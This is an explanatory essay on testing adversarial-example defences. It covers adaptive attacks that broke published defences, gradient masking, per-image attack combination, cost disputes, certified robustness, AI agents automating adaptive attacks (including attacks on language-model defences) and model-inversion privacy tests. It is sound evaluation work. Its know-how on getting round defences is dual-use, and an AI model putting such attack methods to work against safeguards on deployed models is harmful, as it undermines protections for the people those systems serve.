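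A robustness claim can be impossible under its stated norm and budget. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry describe two such cases in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One defence reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change any 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. Another combined several networks using an error-correcting code and reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. A numerically unstable series of logarithms was corrupting this defence's gradients, although its designers had cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking.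 Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Finally, the claim needs a full specification of the defence, including code, weights, the number of internal runs per image and the rule for scoring random outputs. A paper alone is rarely enough. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined rejects an input if PGD needs too many steps to change its label. The paper never defined PGD, and the code left out PGD's usual sign function, which affects the number of steps and therefore which inputs the defence rejects. Working code is also scarce. When Carlini and colleagues assembled the defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, they found 211 suitable papers with public code. They gave up on most of them after a few hours' effort and got the defences from only 46 to run.

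### Combining attacks image by image

An image is robust only if no permitted change makes the model misclassify it, so an evaluator should count it as broken if any attack succeeds. In this invented example, a model classifies ten unchanged images correctly, and an evaluator then runs three attacks.

| Attack | Images it fools | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Square Attack | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 60% |
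| Transfer from a substitute | 3, 6, 8 | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The best single attack leaves 50% accuracy, but the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks. A white-box attacker can run the model privately, see which attack worked on a given image and use that one.

If an evaluator publishes only the three separate scores, readers cannot work out the combined score. It could be anywhere from 0%, if the attacks overlap as little as possible, to 50%, if the weaker attacks succeed only on images where PGD also succeeds. The separate results for LINAC therefore leave its combined accuracy uncertain.

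Combining attacks needn't take much extra computation, because each new attack has to run only on the images on which the previous ones failed. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should score the chosen images on new draws of the defence's randomness, as with a single attack.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They write in their introduction that almost all of the original papers included adaptive attacks, but in their detailed accounts they identify three that did not explicitly do so.

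The attacks on the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. The researchers sent their results to the designers of all thirteen, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, hid its gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2, the values (5, 3, 2.9, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). Raising the third value from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the result to (5, 0, 3.1, 0), so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adversarial training, and 13.1% without it.

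They assumed that if gradient attacks failed, black-box attacks would do no better. The only black-box attack they tried was transfer from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind. They did not try attacks that query the model directly. Their gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's output near a test image. The output stayed roughly constant over a very short distance, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at any point therefore describes only the small plateau around it, not the jumps.

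Their final attack estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. The formula printed in the paper averages the gradients at those points, but the text describes comparing the model's outputs, as SPSA does. Comparing outputs fits the explanation better because it detects the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. With adversarial training alone, a network of this type keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding the defence removed almost all of that robustness.

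The other case, Ensemble Diversity, did not obstruct gradients. It trains several networks together and rewards them for making different predictions about the incorrect classes, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. They had used several attacks, but three were close variants that took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. From its original value, a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

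The table shows what happened as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack, with each row adding to the one before.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

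Most of the drop came from letting PGD run until it converged. Breaking the last images required the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between classes back towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks tend to get stuck in different places.

A poorly chosen loss can also make an attack fail, however long it runs. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses one detector per class and picks the class whose detector scores highest. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But if all the scores rise by the same amount, this loss improves even though the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with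 the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

They stopped there because doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of masked gradients. They thought a much lower figure unlikely but noted that they could not prove it.

### The dispute over attack cost

Athalye and colleagues hold that slowing an attack tenfold does not make a model more robust. Defence designers reply that real attackers have limited time. The case for PELTA relies partly on the server replacing the model before an attacker can finish, and tests of defences against query attacks often stop after a fixed number of queries.

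The attack on k-Winners-Take-All, for example, evaluates the model about two million times per image. If a graphics processor can classify 10,000 small images a second, the attack takes a little over three minutes per image. A defence that made the attack ten times slower would raise this to about half an hour, but an attacker with ten processors could bring it back down to about three minutes.

Such a delay hinders an evaluator more than an attacker. An attacker may need only one adversarial example, whereas an evaluator who tests 1,000 images at half an hour each needs about three weeks on one processor. A slow defence can therefore look robust because nobody has tested it thoroughly. Tramèr and colleagues stopped their attack on Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images, with the defence's accuracy at 43.9% because further tests would have taken too much computation. They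 also ran no tailored experiments on a version of ME-Net that needs about a second to process each image.

Athalye and colleagues are right about claims of white-box robustness. Under the formula, such a claim is true only if no harmful change exists within the budget, and slowing the search for a harmful change does not remove it.

The designers' argument supports a claim about the resources an attack needs. To be useful, the claim should specify the attacker's limit in queries, processor hours or money, and show how the attack's success rate rises as that limit grows. It should also be based on the most efficient adaptive attack available, since a better algorithm can suddenly reduce the resources needed. Cryptographers often make such claims, but they rely on much larger factors. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, so a tenfold slowdown is equivalent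 to adding only about 3.3 bits.

*AutoAdvExBench* sets no limit on an attacker's computation or failed attempts, but Carlini and colleagues strongly encourage researchers to report what their attacks cost.

### Three claims rewritten

The following claims are invented, as are their numbers. All of them concern CIFAR-10 and $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255.

A designer of a randomised purifier might write that it "cannot be differentiated and therefore keeps 88% accuracy under white-box attack". This treats a failed gradient attack as evidence of robustness. A testable version would be:

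> The released purifier and classifier run once per image with new random numbers. They label 92% of the 10,000 unchanged test images correctly. We claim that they keep an average accuracy of at least 40% against an attacker who knows everything except those random numbers. Our strongest combination of attacks reduced average accuracy to 42%. It included BPDA with three differentiable approximations, EOT with enough draws that doubling them made no difference, Square Attack, and transfer from adversarially trained models with the same purifier.

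This is a white-box claim. A critic who brings the average accuracy below 40% has refuted it, whatever method they used. The 42% is only an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy, but the list of attacks lets readers judge how hard the designer tried to break the defence.

For a keyed defence, the original might be "80% white-box accuracy, protected by $2^{64}$ possible keys". The rewritten version states what is secret:

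> One attacker knew the method, the training data and the classifier's weights, but did not have the 64-bit key and could not query the model. This attacker reduced accuracy to 35%. An attacker who also had the key reduced it to 2%.

Only the 2% is a white-box result, because a white-box attacker has everything needed to run the model, including the key.

A defence that claims white-box robustness may keep secret the random numbers it draws for each new input, but not a fixed random key, which is part of the model, much like its weights. The weights also start out as random numbers, so if a fixed random secret were acceptable, a defender could hide the entire network and still claim white-box robustness.

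For an enclave, the original claim might be that "moving the first layers into protected hardware raises robust accuracy from 0% to 90%". The rewritten version is:

> We assume that the enclave does not leak. The attacker owns the device, can run the model as often as they like and can read everything outside the enclave. This attacker reduced accuracy to 15% using methods that included a substitute model fitted to the hidden layers, public pre-trained weights and Square Attack. Accuracy under white-box attack is 0%, the same as without the enclave.

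The last sentence needs no experiment, because an enclave changes where $F$ is computed but not its outputs. $F$ therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. This applies to PELTA too. But a keyed transformation changes the function, so the defended model's white-box accuracy could be higher or lower than the original's, and the evaluator has to measure it with the key.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

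Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker, so it is a natural benchmark for white-box claims. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy measured with any other attack. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, on Nicholas Carlini's web page *Initial Query*, the top model has 93.27% accuracy on clean images and 71.07% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Its training used an additional 50 million synthetic images. In the ICLR 2018 study, adversarial training had kept 47% accuracy at almost the same budget. The leaderboard accepts new models, so the record may have risen since 2024.

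A claim of much higher robustness than this without adversarial training deserves extra scrutiny. CLIPure's original 91.1% was about 20 points above the leaderboard's top score and turned out to depend on a disconnected gradient. Ensemble Diversity had shown the same warning sign on a smaller scale. Its paper reported 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, but did not mention this surprising result in the main text.

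RobustBench disagrees with Tramèr and colleagues about how much an evaluation must be tailored to each defence. It argues that a standard set of attacks can usually estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which models may enter, for example by excluding classifiers with zero gradients. A standard AutoAttack score is therefore not an adequate test for most defences that hide gradients. RobustBench also accepts adaptive evaluations, particularly where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

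Certified defences come with a proof that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of an image. The two-pixel classifier from the earlier examples, without its rounding filter, is simple enough to certify by hand. Its score is $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.1$, so changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $5\varepsilon$. If an image scores 0.2, no attack, known or not yet invented, can bring the score down to zero with an $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 0.04.

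Adding the rounding filter invalidates this certificate, because changing a pixel by 0.001 can push it across a rounding threshold and change its filtered value by 0.1. A step that hides the gradient can therefore also make robustness harder to prove.

Randomised smoothing is a way to certify large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability $p$ greater than one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

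$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified length is 0.32. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, including the noise distribution, but it is for the $\ell_2$ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5/255 each is enough to reach a length of 0.32, so the result does not certify the image at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

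A model's certified accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly with a certificate covering the whole budget. This is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Reporting both gives the range in which the robust accuracy must lie. A low certified accuracy can mean that the model is weak or that the proof method underestimates its robustness.

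### Can AI agents run adaptive attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers could not automate adaptive attacks because every defence needed its own adjustments. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark, whose results are relevant to this conclusion, contains the 51 implementations described earlier and 24 known defences that researchers had rewritten as exercises for a self-study course, to make them easy to analyse. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

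The table combines results from March 2025 with those in Carlini and colleagues' conference version, published that July.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March version gives the count behind the 13% as both six and nine broken defences out of 51. On either count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on the exercises than on the real defences. Claude Opus 4 scored barely higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so results on tidy code are a poor guide to performance on research code.

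An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because much of the agents' difficulty had nothing to do with robustness. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Giving an agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

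A perfect score may also be impossible, because the benchmark includes adversarial training. A model with 87% accuracy on clean images and a true robust accuracy of 47% would never count as broken, however good the attack.

The agents' attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March tests. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on this benchmark, and the 37% probably understates what current agents can do. The closest recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks produced this way. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that testing language-model defences against fixed sets of attacks often overestimates how well the defences work, as it does for image defences.

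### The same mistake in tests of privacy

Evaluators have also mistaken failed attacks for protection when testing defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct its private training data. In a typical test, the attacker has the weights of a face-recognition model and follows its gradient to search an image generator's outputs for a face that the model assigns to a particular person. The evaluator then uses a separate classifier to check whether the result looks like that person.

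Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences, three models trained with common techniques and one undefended model. They kept the standard attack's generator but changed its loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of reconstructions that the separate classifier recognised as the right person.

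| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest of the standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows, and it looked the most private of these models under that attack. Under the adapted attacks, it leaked more than MID or TL-DMI. MID and Trap-MID looked about equally private under the standard attack, but the adapted attacks produced recognisable faces far more often from Trap-MID. Testing defences with a fixed attack can therefore rank them wrongly as well as overstate how well they work.

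Smith and colleagues also found that the result depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of the images, while an adversarially trained classifier did so in 90.1% of the same images.
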